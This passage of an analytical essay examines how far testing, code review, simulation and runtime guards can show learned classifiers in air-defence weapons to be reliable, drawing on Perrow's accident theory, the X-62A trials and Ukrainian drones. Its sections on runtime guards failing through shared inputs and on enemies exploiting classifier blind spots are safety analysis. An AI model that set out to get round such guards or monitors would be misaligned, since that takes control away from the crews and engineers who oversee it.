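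Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit in a form that is easier to remember. They considered an observer with no prior opinion of a program who has watched it run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t + t₀)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. The same formula holds almost exactly for tracks, so a classifier that has labeled 300,000 tracks without an error has about an even chance of labeling the next 300,000 correctly.

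Finding and fixing faults does not remove this limit. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from tests of a command-and-control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones seldom show up. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

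A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure from the repair. This is harder for a learned component than for a rule set, because a programmer who changes one rule can often show which inputs it affects and keep the earlier test results for the rest. Retraining can change any of a network's answers, so engineers have to restart the count of failure-free trials after each round unless they can show that the change was local.

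Designers sometimes hope to avoid the problem by building several versions and taking a vote among their outputs. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

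Networks trained on the same examples are also likely to share weaknesses. The radar networks that Li and colleagues examined all relied partly on the ground around the vehicle, so a change of ground could cause several of them to fail at once. A vote among the networks would not catch this common-mode failure.

### Failures that need several conditions at once

Many dangerous situations combine conditions that are harmless separately. Take a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken, which has left its agreed corridor and which is descending steeply. If each condition holds for one flight in 100, and the three are independent, they coincide in

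1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

of flights. A team that tests on randomly chosen flights needs about three million of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the combination once. With 300,000 flights it has a 26 per cent chance. So a classifier that always fails on this combination would pass the 300,000-trial test about three times in four. It would deserve to pass, since its failure rate really is below one in 100,000.

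Such a small rate is reassuring only if the conditions are independent, and in war they may share a cause. Battle damage can disable an aircraft's transponder, force it off its route and make it descend. If one flight in 1,000 returns in that state, the three conditions occur together a thousand times more often than multiplying their separate rates would suggest.

Testers can construct a combination of conditions instead of waiting for it to turn up, and combinatorial testing is a systematic way to do so. The tester lists the factors that might matter and gives each a few values. A program then builds a small set of tests, called a covering array, in which every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, appears at least once. With 20 yes-or-no factors there are 1,140 triples with eight combinations each, or 9,120 in all, and each test covers 1,140 of them. At least eight tests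 are therefore needed, and a practical array needs up to two or three times that many. About 24 constructed tests can do what would take three million random ones, as long as the three conditions are on the tester's list.

The case for testing combinations of only a few factors comes from records of real software failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Of 109 medical-device recalls with enough detail to judge, 97 per cent involved flaws that a test of all pairs of settings would have exposed, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the recorded failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and his colleagues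 inferred that testing all combinations of four to six factors comes close to exhaustive testing.

They qualified this in two ways. Testers must divide factors with continuous values, such as speed, into classes whose members the software treats alike. The method may also work less well for real-time software, in which failures can depend on the order of events. Both points matter for air defence, because a track has a continuous speed, height and dive angle, and the invented failure described earlier, in which three rules interacted, happened only because two aircraft crossed before one of them dived.

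### Why covering the pairs is weaker evidence for a network

In rule-based software, a tester can read the classes of speed from the code. If the code treats all speeds below 1,000 metres per second alike, one test at 450 represents the whole range. A network does not list its classes, so the tester has to guess them.

A small network shows how the guess can go wrong. Suppose the classifier should label a track a missile when its speed is above 1,000 metres per second and an aircraft otherwise. Let s again be the speed divided by 1,000, and let a network with four hidden units compute

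a = max(0, s − 0.48)

b = max(0, s − 0.50)

c = max(0, s − 0.52)

d = max(0, s − 0.99)

score = 100 × (a − 2b + c + d) − 1

with a score above zero meaning "missile". A tester picks one track in each of three speed classes: 450, 600 and 1,200 metres per second. The scores are −1, −1 and 20, so all three labels are right. But at 500 metres per second a is 0.02, the other units give zero, and the score is 1. The network labels every track between 490 and 510 metres per second a missile, including a fast friendly jet. If the tester combines the same three speeds with every value of every other factor, the tests will still miss the band.

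A programmer could write the same mistake into a rule set, but only by putting the numbers 490 and 510 in the code, where a colleague could see them. Branch testing, which requires testers to make the program take every branch, would also force someone to try a speed between those two numbers. The network's only written condition compares the score with zero, and the three tests already produce both outcomes, so branch testing would not require another.

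Researchers have tried to give networks an equivalent of branch testing. The simplest is neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test activates. In the example, the track at 1,200 metres per second activates all four units, so neuron coverage is complete while the band remains untested. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), Sun, Huang and Kroening showed that testers can easily reach full neuron coverage on a network that can still be fooled by trivial changes to its inputs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) finds a more basic fault in this family of measures, that they ignore the statistical way a network reaches its answers.

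Training doesn't always produce a band like this one. Such bands are most likely where examples are scarce, and the output of many networks will change smoothly between tested speeds. But the tests don't show which case applies, and reading the network usually doesn't either.

Some specialists draw the opposite conclusion and favour combinatorial testing for networks because branch testing is impossible. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a page from the US standards institute that employs Kuhn, argues that coverage of input combinations may be the only way to judge whether tests of such systems are adequate. It cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that occurred only because four factors combined: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. In a study it lists by Klück and colleagues, tests covering all combinations of three factors found every type of fault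 in the automated driving systems under test, while random testing and a search algorithm did not always. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) also found pairwise tests useful for exposing defects in networks, though its experiments did not go beyond pairs.

These results show that constructed combinations find failures efficiently, but not how many failures remain. The finding that most failures involve only a few factors comes from human-written programs, where a fault is typically a programmer's oversight about a handful of conditions. A network that identifies a vehicle in a radar image uses thousands of pixels at once, and it is uncertain whether its mistakes also depend on only a few nameable factors. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier combinatorial methods for networks aimed at diverse tests and did not model how combined disturbances change the network's behaviour.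 Even for ordinary software, NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* warns that combinatorial testing does not guarantee finding every defect.

Combinatorial methods may help more when engineers apply them to the training set. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of values that appear in a set of data. In Shaya's experiment with missing depression angles, a simple table of vehicle types against angles would have shown the ten empty cells before anyone trained the network.

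### When an enemy chooses the inputs

The 3/n limit holds for the mix of situations in the test. If that mix changes, the limit changes too, even if the classifier does not. Suppose 300,000 clean trials included only 300 tracks of low, slow drones, because drones were rare when the team collected its data. For drones alone, the limit is 3/300, or one in 100. If an enemy then sends so many that a fifth of all tracks are drones, the same clean tests support an overall claim of only

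1/5 × 1/100 = 1/500

which is 200 times weaker than the original one in 100,000. The classifier may still be excellent on drones, but the tests no longer provide evidence of it.

An enemy will look for the inputs that fail. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence*, Jatho and Kroll (2022), a US Navy commander and a computer scientist, compare this with camouflage, which armies have long used against human eyes. They argue that a classifier's score on test pictures does not carry over to battle, where rain, dirt on a lens, jamming and deliberate deception alter what the sensors receive. Engineers can train a network to cope with one kind of distortion, but the improvement does not extend to other kinds. Jatho and Kroll do not expect extra sensors to solve the problem. More sensors make deception harder in one way, but they also add inputs to manipulate, and the number of possible deceptions grows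 faster than the number of valid inputs.

How often a failure occurs in tests is irrelevant once an opponent has found it. A pilot who knew of the band between 490 and 510 metres per second could choose to fly inside or outside it. Rule sets have the same weakness in principle. If a rule never labels anything slower than 1,000 metres per second a missile, a missile that arrives at 990 gets through, and the enemy may learn the threshold from a captured weapon or by watching what the weapon fires at.

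Defenders know more about the weaknesses of a rule set than about those of a trained function, because they can list the rules' thresholds, work out which ones an enemy could exploit and watch for attempts. In April 2026 the US advocacy group ARI accepted that older rule-based weapons have caused tragic accidents, but noted that engineers could trace the causes afterwards. It argued that trained functions give confident wrong answers outside the conditions of their training, without a sign that the crew would recognise. Shaya's scene-change test supports part of this argument, since accuracy collapsed with no enemy involved.

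### What engineers can learn from code

The 3/n limit does not depend on what is inside the function, so it applies to 200 rules and to 200 million weights alike. Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, were writing about hand-written programs, many of which now control airliners. A supporter of learned components can fairly object that nobody showed those programs to be reliable by testing alone either. If testing were the only evidence, the critics' argument would count equally against both kinds of software.

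Engineers can read code as well as test it, and they can measure which parts of it their tests have exercised. The strictest such measure in common use, modified condition/decision coverage, applies to life-critical aviation software. It requires tests in which every decision in the code takes each possible outcome and every condition within a decision is shown to change the outcome independently. For the rule "speed above 1,000 and dive angle above 30", three tests are enough: a fast, steep track, a fast, shallow one and a slow, steep one. NIST cites a NASA study in which this kind of testing typically took 85 per cent or more of the development budget, and it considers neural networks difficult if not impossible to test in this way.

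The US Navy's weapon-safety reviewers also follow a military standard, MIL-STD-882E, that requires a thorough check of the code for any function they rate as critical. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, call that check impractical for machine-learning functions. They propose lowering the rating by giving a person a part in the decision, for example through a display that shows what the function is about to do and a control to stop it. This satisfies the standard without making the function more reliable. It helps only if the person can notice a mistake in time, and a battery crew may have only seconds. Jatho and Kroll imagine a system that is right 98 per cent of the time beside a trained soldier who is right 88 per cent of the time, and doubt that the soldier would question it under fire.

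Reading code has limits too, because it doesn't show engineers the rules that nobody thought to write. The F-22's date-line fault and the clock error that made a Patriot battery miss an incoming missile in 1991 were both in ordinary code, and both got through development. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, ask what even perfect coverage of the code reveals about its response to rare inputs. Code also gets harder to read as rules accumulate, so a program that has grown as XCON did loses much of the advantage of being readable.

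The critics' case is therefore strongest where a network would replace a small rule set that engineers can read and test completely, such as a check of a friendly code, and weakest where it would replace a large, tangled one. Mathematical proof can provide some of the assurance that testing cannot, and engineers have proved certain properties of the small networks developed for aircraft collision avoidance.

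### Evidence from before the tests

Another reply is that engineers always know something about a component before testing it, including how it was developed, how similar ones have performed and what reviewers found. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with test results. Overly optimistic prior beliefs can make the result too optimistic, so conservative versions of the method assume the least favourable prior beliefs that fit what the engineers are willing to state.

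Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure, before any testing, that a classifier fails at most once in a million tracks. They want to be 95 per cent sure that it fails at most once in 100,000. The conservative calculation puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly one in a million and the other 10 per cent just above one in 100,000, where a bad classifier is hardest to expose. After n clean trials, their confidence is

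0.9 × e^(−n/1,000,000) ÷ [0.9 × e^(−n/1,000,000) + 0.1 × e^(−n/100,000)]

which reaches 95 per cent at about 83,000 trials, a little over a quarter of the 300,000 that testing alone would need. The saving depends heavily on the starting belief. If the engineers are only 50 per cent sure, they need about 327,000 clean trials, more than the plain limit requires.

So the question becomes where a justified 90 per cent could come from. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for one source, the record of a development method. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the expected probability that it will succeed next time is

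(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight successes out of eight give an estimated success rate of 90 per cent. But a success here is a component that fails at most once in a million tracks, and a team would need about three million trials without a failure to show that for each of the eight. Some products can build up that much evidence through long service. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in 1990. Air-defence weapons spend most of their lives in peacetime, so their service record contains few of the situations that matter.

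Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to support claims of extreme reliability. It is still worthwhile for a claim of one failure in 100,000. It helps more for a rule set than for a network, because a code review can raise the engineers' confidence before the first test. For a network, they would have to rely on the quality of the training data and on earlier networks of the same kind, whose record may not carry over to a new radar or region.

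### Simulated flights

Simulation removes the shortage of flights. At one simulated flight a second, a single computer completes three million in 35 days. The simulator also records what each object is, so nobody has to label it afterwards.

Testers can also make rare cases common. In the earlier example, they can set the broken transponder, the missed corridor and the steep descent each to occur in half of all simulated flights. The combination then occurs in one flight in eight, and 23 flights give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. To estimate the real failure rate, they multiply each failure on that combination by the combination's real probability divided by its simulated one, here 0.000008. They can also use a search program to look for failures. In a 2018 study of a car's camera-based control system by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, listed by NIST, such a program found 78 per cent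 more distinct critical scenarios than a simpler search did.

Simulation tests only the conditions that the simulator's programmers included. If they did not know that the radar sometimes swaps the codes of two crossing aircraft, no simulated aircraft will lose its friendly code that way, however many flights the team runs. If engineers also train a network in the simulator, it can learn features that exist only there, as the radar networks learned the ground in MSTAR. It will then do well in simulated tests and worse against real tracks.

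A simulator can produce realistic missile speeds and dive angles in any quantity, because missile flight follows well-understood physics. False tracks, jamming and the behaviour of frightened pilots are much harder to simulate, and they put friendly aircraft in the most danger. A team can check a simulator against recorded flights, but the recordings contain few of the rare cases the team needs to simulate.

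### Official testing in 2025 and 2026

Standards bodies acknowledge most of these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but recognises that extreme reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. On a page last updated in June 2026, NIST calls testing autonomous systems that include neural networks "an unsolved problem".

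*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In its defence act for 2026, Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for military AI, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three and set up none of them. A strategy issued in January 2026 also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law.

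Kane and Chaudhry, one of whom works for an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, direct most of their criticism at general-purpose language models, which change every few months. They regard older, single-purpose systems as a better fit for the Pentagon's practice of testing a system once and then deploying it. A track classifier would fit that practice only until someone retrained it. They report that in 2024 the Pentagon's Maven targeting software identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. No newer public figures show whether that gap has closed. About a hundred pictures are enough to detect a gap that wide, but testing for failures of one in 100,000 would need thousands of times as many pictures and far more staff.

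*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. It covers AI agents that plan and act over many steps and excludes simple classifiers, but its starting requirement applies to both. Testers must be able to bound the possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole. Where they cannot, the paper recommends narrower claims, with a stated range of missions, limits that software enforces during operation and an expiry date for the evidence.

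For a track classifier, a narrower claim might cover only certain speeds, heights and regions, and a runtime guard could pass any track outside those limits to the crew. The team would still need 300,000 error-free trials inside the limits to claim no more than one error in 100,000, but it could choose limits for which it has enough tracks to test. It would have to repeat the trials when the network, the radar or the enemy's tactics changed.

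## The view that complexity lies in the structure of the whole system

Supporters of learned components count the rules that a network replaces, and critics ask whether anyone can test or read the result. Both look inside the component, but Perrow would have started with the radar that feeds it, the crew who read its labels and the launchers that act on them. In his view, a network makes a weapon simpler or more complex only to the extent that it changes how these parts affect one another.

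An accident that involved no learned component shows why Perrow looked for complexity in the structure of the whole system. In 1994 two US fighters shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow recounts Scott Snook's study of the case. The sky was clear, the helicopters had announced their route, and no enemy had been active there for a year. The fighter pilots had called the helicopters by radio and flown past once to look. Snook traced the shootdown, one bad outcome in more than 1,000 missions, to many small mistakes, wrong assumptions and organisations that did not fit together.

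### Perrow's list applied to one battery

In an invented example, a battery's software classifies tracks with 200 rules. Its engineers replace those rules with a network that receives the same numbers from the tracker and returns the same labels. The radar, the data links to neighbouring batteries, the rules of engagement and the crew stay the same. The table applies Perrow's eight features of complex systems to this battery before and after the swap.

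| Feature | With 200 rules | With a network | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Friendly and hostile aircraft share the airspace that one radar watches | Same | None |
| Common-mode connections | One radar feeds every step, and every battery has a copy of the rules | Same radar, and every battery has a copy of the weights | Small in one battery, larger across a fleet |
| Interconnected subsystems | Labels affect identification, firing and the tracks sent to other batteries | Same | None |
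| Limited substitutions | The crew can adjust some thresholds | The crew can't adjust the weights but may be able to switch back to the old rules | Fewer options |
| Feedback loops | The radar looks more often at tracks with a threatening label | Same, plus a new loop if engineers retrain on the network's own labels | None, or worse |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Dozens of thresholds and modes | Perhaps one confidence threshold | Fewer controls |
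| Indirect information | The crew sees a symbol on a screen | Same | None |
| Limited understanding | Engineers can find the rule behind a label | Engineers usually can't find a readable reason | Worse |

Perrow gave no weights for the eight features, so the last column has no meaningful total. The clearest gain, fewer controls, is also smaller than it looks. Lowering one threshold in a rule set may affect only fast, low tracks, while lowering the network's confidence threshold catches more missiles of every kind and mislabels more aircraft of every kind. The network's threshold therefore lacks the single purpose that each control has in Perrow's linear systems.

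The loss of understanding mainly affects engineers, because the crew of the rule-based battery may never have known which rule produced a label, particularly if the screen showed only the label.

The unchanged entries matter because many possible accidents don't involve the classifier. If the battery is counted as eight parts (radar, tracker, classifier, identification, engagement rules, launchers, data link and crew), they form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. The classifier belongs to 7 pairs and 21 groups. The other 21 pairs and 35 groups stay the same after the swap, so a fault in the data link that misleads a tired crew is as likely as before.

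Coupling may change even if the equipment stays the same. The crew has the same number of seconds to respond to an incoming missile whichever software labels it. But if commanders come to trust the network and let the battery fire without a crew member's approval, they remove one of the few points where the process could pause. Bianchi and colleagues recommend loosening the coupling when a language model is connected to a self-driving car, by adding a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. In a battery, confirmation uses some of the available seconds, so the designer has to choose between allowing a pause and firing sooner.

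### One model across a fleet

Copying one network to every battery creates a common-mode connection that inspecting a single battery would not reveal. Suppose 100 batteries run 100 unrelated programs, each with a 1 per cent chance of misreading a new kind of decoy. The decoy fools one battery on average, and neighbouring batteries can help expose the mistake. If all 100 run the same network, the average is still one, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the decoy fools none of them and a 1 per cent chance that it fools them all.

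A rule set copied to every battery has the same weakness, so replacing the rules with a network does not create the problem, but it can make it harder to manage. With rules, crews can set some thresholds locally, so batteries differ somewhat, and engineers who learn of a bad rule can tell every unit exactly when to distrust it. If a network fails, they may know only that one battery made a mistake.

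Maintenance can also introduce a shared cause of failure. Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined Lockheed airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all its engines at once, because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs. The engines were separate, but they shared a maintenance procedure. Nagy and Miller warn of a similar problem in weapons with learned components. In their invented example, a ship's crew downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The transfer stops several times, and the check that should detect damage goes wrong. The crew believes the file is good, and nobody aboard could find the damage by reading the weights.

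Perrow's account of the year 2000 problem gives some reason for optimism. Programmers had stored years as two digits, a common cause of failure that could have disabled many systems at once. Extensive repairs prevented most of the trouble, and the remaining failures stayed isolated, which Perrow took as evidence that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Batteries that share one network but make their own decisions resemble those separate computers. The comparison weakens if the batteries exchange labels automatically, and breaks down if an enemy finds one weakness and uses it against all of them on the same night.

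Sharing a model also affects who can respond to a surprise. Perrow thought that tightly coupled systems need central control, because the process is fast and only the top level sees all of it, and that complex systems need local control, because only the people nearest to a small failure can understand it. A system that is both therefore has contradictory needs. A network that engineers train at one site and send to every unit moves decisions towards the centre, which helps when the engineers have seen the problem before but hinders when a crew is the first to encounter it.

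### The checks that translation software lost

Engineers can replace one step with a network and leave the others in place, or they can train one network to do several steps, as has already happened in machine translation. According to Bianchi and colleagues, early translation programs worked in stages. One stage labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, another chose words in the target language, and a later one added the correct endings. Modern systems use a single network for the whole job.

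Bianchi and colleagues write that in language software built in stages, each stage required sanity checks, which would flag problems and keep errors from spreading. For example, if the first stage labelled "watch" a noun in "the guards watch the gate", a check could notice that the sentence had no verb and stop the program before the second stage looked up the word for a timepiece. A single network has no stages to check between, and they call its output "inscrutable".

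The article is a short essay with no count of the errors that the old checks caught or missed. Networks replaced the older programs largely because the networks translated better, and a check catches only the kinds of error that a programmer anticipated. The essay therefore shows that a means of inspection disappeared, but not that errors became more common or more harmful.

Inspecting the results passed between stages may be more useful in a weapon than in translation. A program can check between tracking and classification whether an aircraft's speed has jumped by an impossible amount, and between classification and identification whether a supposed ballistic missile has followed a ballistic path. If one network turns radar echoes directly into a recommendation to fire, neither check has the data it needs. Engineers can train the network to report speeds and labels as well, but they then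 need evidence that its recommendation depends on the values it reports.

Counting the merged network as one part would make the battery look simple. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) accept that treating a large model as one component may seem to reduce interactions, but they argue that its design packs "a vast array of components, inputs, and human discretion into one component". AUC is a common score for classifiers, and they also argue that good scores describe a component while safety depends on the system around it.

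### Perrow's argument for modules

In *Complexity, Catastrophe, and Modularity* (2008), Perrow argued for dividing systems into modules. A module is a part that other parts can use only through a narrow connection, for example by sending it six numbers and receiving one label. Langlois (2023), in *Imprisoning Complexity in Modules*, explains that the complexity stays inside the module, so a change there has less effect on distant parts. Eight parts have 28 links if they can all affect one another, but seven if each passes its result only to the next.

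Perrow applied the idea to software in a draft from March of the same year, *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2008). He thought faulty code was everywhere, but that mistakes in specifications and management did more damage in most systems. He considered faulty code most dangerous in integrated rather than modular architectures, where one bad part could compromise much larger ones. In the published version, Perrow (2011) blamed managers and wrote that large, dominant companies favour integrated designs. He was writing about attacks on critical infrastructure, not about neural networks.

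Perrow's argument supports either side of the dispute, depending on how engineers use the network. If 200 rules are spread across a program and read data from the tracker, the identification step and the firing settings, replacing them with one network behind a narrow interface makes the weapon more modular. Perrow accepted that new technology can do this, and gave the example of the jet engine, which is more linear than the piston engine. If the network instead handles every step from echo to firing recommendation, the weapon becomes more integrated, and the loss of checks in translation is the better comparison.

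An interface can also look narrow but carry information that the designers did not mean the component to use. The radar networks each received only a single picture, but they had learned to use the ground around the vehicle, so a change of soil could affect the label. Perrow called this kind of unplanned connection complex.

Modularity reduces performance. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that engineers avoid making every system linear and loosely coupled because such designs are often less efficient. The designers of air traffic control deliberately accept this inefficiency. They divide the sky into sectors, limit handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A missile battery can limit handovers in the same way, but it has no way to keep an attacker at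 a distance.

### How a runtime guard works

A runtime guard limits what a component can do, which lets engineers use one they can't fully check. Suppose a learned program is flying an aircraft that must stay above 1,500 metres. Before the aircraft carries out a movement the program proposes, the guard reads the height and rate of descent, preferably from instruments the program does not use. It then calculates the lowest height the aircraft would reach if the guard took over at that moment. If that height is above 1,500 metres, the guard lets the command through. Otherwise it blocks the command, pulls the aircraft up with simple, well-tested software and alerts the pilot.

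The guard has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. If v is the rate of descent, t the delay before the recovery begins and a the upward acceleration during the recovery, the height at which it must act is

trigger height = floor + v × t + v² / (2a)

If the aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second, the delay is half a second and the upward acceleration is 30 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 75 metres during the delay and 375 while it pulls up. The guard must therefore act at 1,950 metres to keep the aircraft from dropping below 1,500. If the aircraft is descending at 300 metres per second, the guard must act at 3,150 metres. An engineer can prove this calculation correct without knowing anything about the network, as long as the measurements are right and the aircraft can achieve the assumed acceleration.

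This works because the aircraft has a safe action, which is to climb. Leveson and colleagues give the example of landings on aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can call off a landing, because in peacetime there is almost always room for the aircraft to go round again. At a busy airport, the same manoeuvre has brought aircraft close to others taking off on a crossing runway. An air-defence battery has no action that is safe in every case, because holding fire protects the aircraft if the track is friendly but exposes a city if it is a missile.

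A guard on a track classifier therefore reduces one kind of mistake by increasing another. Suppose it blocks 90 per cent of the network's false missile labels and 1 per cent of the true ones. A false-label rate of one in 100,000 friendly flights falls to one in a million, but one in every 100 correctly labelled missiles now goes to the crew for a second look. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many seconds the crew has, which the guard can't change.

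Perrow doubted safety devices because each one is also a part that can fail or mislead. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. They add that putting a barrier between two events in an accident only creates a different chain of events, which includes the barrier's failure.

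Adding a guard as a ninth part raises the number of possible pairs of parts in the battery from 28 to 36, but a well-designed guard uses few of the eight new pairs. It might read one sensor, receive the network's proposal and send one command. If the guard takes its data from the same tracker as the network, however, one tracking error can affect both, even though they look like independent checks. For example, if the tracker confuses two crossing aircraft, it may report an impossible speed for one of them. The network may then label that aircraft a missile, and the guard will confirm the label because it relies on the same speed.

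People may also rely on a safeguard too much. The managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather did so partly because each joint had a second sealing ring, but the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. Kroll and colleagues describe a different error at Boeing. When the company added an automatic subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, nobody told the pilots about key differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. So a safeguard that has worked on one weapon would need new evidence on another.

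### Learned air combat on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force's test pilot school uses to try out experimental control software in flight. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, engineers trained programs for close-range air combat and began flying them on the aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to head-on passes. According to DARPA, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour during these passes.

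The learned program did not move the F-16's control surfaces directly. It worked through a separate system that the aircraft carries for experiments, which disconnects the experimental software when the aircraft goes beyond set limits. Two safety pilots on board could also disconnect the program by hand, and in either case the ordinary flight controls would take over. The separate system was a runtime guard, and the pilots were a second one. DARPA reported that the pilots did not have to disconnect the program during the dogfights.

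DARPA's April 2024 announcement also confirms a figure repeated in news reports: the team made over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights, or about 4,800 lines per flight. The total does not separate the learned programs from the software around them, and it may count the same line each time engineers changed it. Even so, it fits poorly with the idea that training a function removes most of the programming, because an aircraft with a learned pilot still needed a great deal of conventional code, which engineers kept changing.

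The test safety record is good but short. Even if all 21 flights had passed without a takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13 per cent of flights, by the calculation used earlier for clean trials. The results also cannot properly be combined, because the software changed between flights. The engineers could change it so quickly mainly because a mistake in the new software had few ways to cause an accident. The opponent was friendly, the combat was simulated and the aircraft had an independent way back to normal flight. In Perrow's terms, they had put an opaque component into a fairly linear and loosely coupled test. A combat mission would remove several of those protections, including the cooperative opponent.

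### Drones that finish the attack alone

Ukrainian attack drones are the strongest case for the other side, because a trained function can simplify the structure that Perrow cared about. Usually, a pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target by radio. The pilot, the radio link and the video signal all have to work until the last second. Jamming can cut the link, and a low-flying drone may lose it behind a hill or a row of trees just before impact.

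With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area and selects a target on the screen. A small computer on the drone then tracks that target in the camera picture and steers towards it, so the attack can continue after the link is lost. The last few hundred metres no longer depend on the link or the pilot's delayed reactions, and one jammer can no longer disable every drone in its range at that stage.

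Autonomous navigation reportedly makes drones much more likely to succeed. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025), from the British defence institute RUSI, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's pilot-steered drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent for manual control and 70 to 80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation.

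At the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, a unit needs about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than one and a half with it. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, it must send 15 drones without the software and two with it. These calculations assume that each attempt is independent, but a single jammer can make that assumption false.

These are estimates from people close to the fighting, and neither study reports a controlled trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. The gain in success rate also depends on the baseline. It is about fivefold over Bondar's figure for manual control, but about two and a half times over the 20 to 40 per cent implied by Watling and Reynolds. Units with newer equipment may also have better pilots or easier targets. Some guidance modules track a patch of the image with conventional methods and use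 little or no learning, so the figures are better evidence for the value of autonomy on the drone than for the value of a neural network.

By Perrow's list, the drone loses a common-mode connection, a feedback loop and several controls in the last seconds of the attack. Its coupling becomes tighter, because a pilot who has lost the link can't call it off if a civilian car pulls in front of the target or the software switches to a similar vehicle nearby. The hit rates don't measure such mistakes, and they count a hit on the wrong vehicle as a success unless someone checks what was hit.

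The drone's small warhead limits the harm from any one mistake, which makes the tradeoff more attractive than for a long-range interceptor whose target might be an airliner. Running the same software on thousands of drones would bring back the problem of a shared model. For example, an opponent who found a paint pattern that made one tracker lose its target could use it against all of them.

### Criticisms of Perrow's theory

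The count of eight parts and 28 pairs used above is flawed because it treats 200 rules as one part, and this flaw leads directly to the best-known objection. If an analyst counts each rule separately, the battery has 207 parts and 21,321 pairs, and replacing the rules with a network appears to remove more than 99 per cent of the pairs. If the analyst also counts the network's 16 hidden units, the new battery has 23 parts and 253 pairs. Perrow's definition does not establish which way of counting is right, so supporters and critics of learned components can each choose the one that suits them.

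Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, calls Perrow's concepts "ill-defined" and says this leaves serious doubt about what the theory covers. Perrow had admitted a related weakness in his book, that he may have judged some industries complex because he already knew they had system accidents, and then looked for evidence of complexity. He wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" in a scheme developed from the cases it was meant to explain, and that others would have to test it on new cases with stricter concepts.

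He later replied that researchers had begun to do so. In *Accidents, Normal* he cites Wolf and Berniker, who devised measures of complexity and coupling for petrochemical plants, and says that their results support the theory and even extend it. This answers the charge that nobody could measure the concepts. It helps less with a battery, where an analyst would first need to decide how to count a crew, a firing order and a network.

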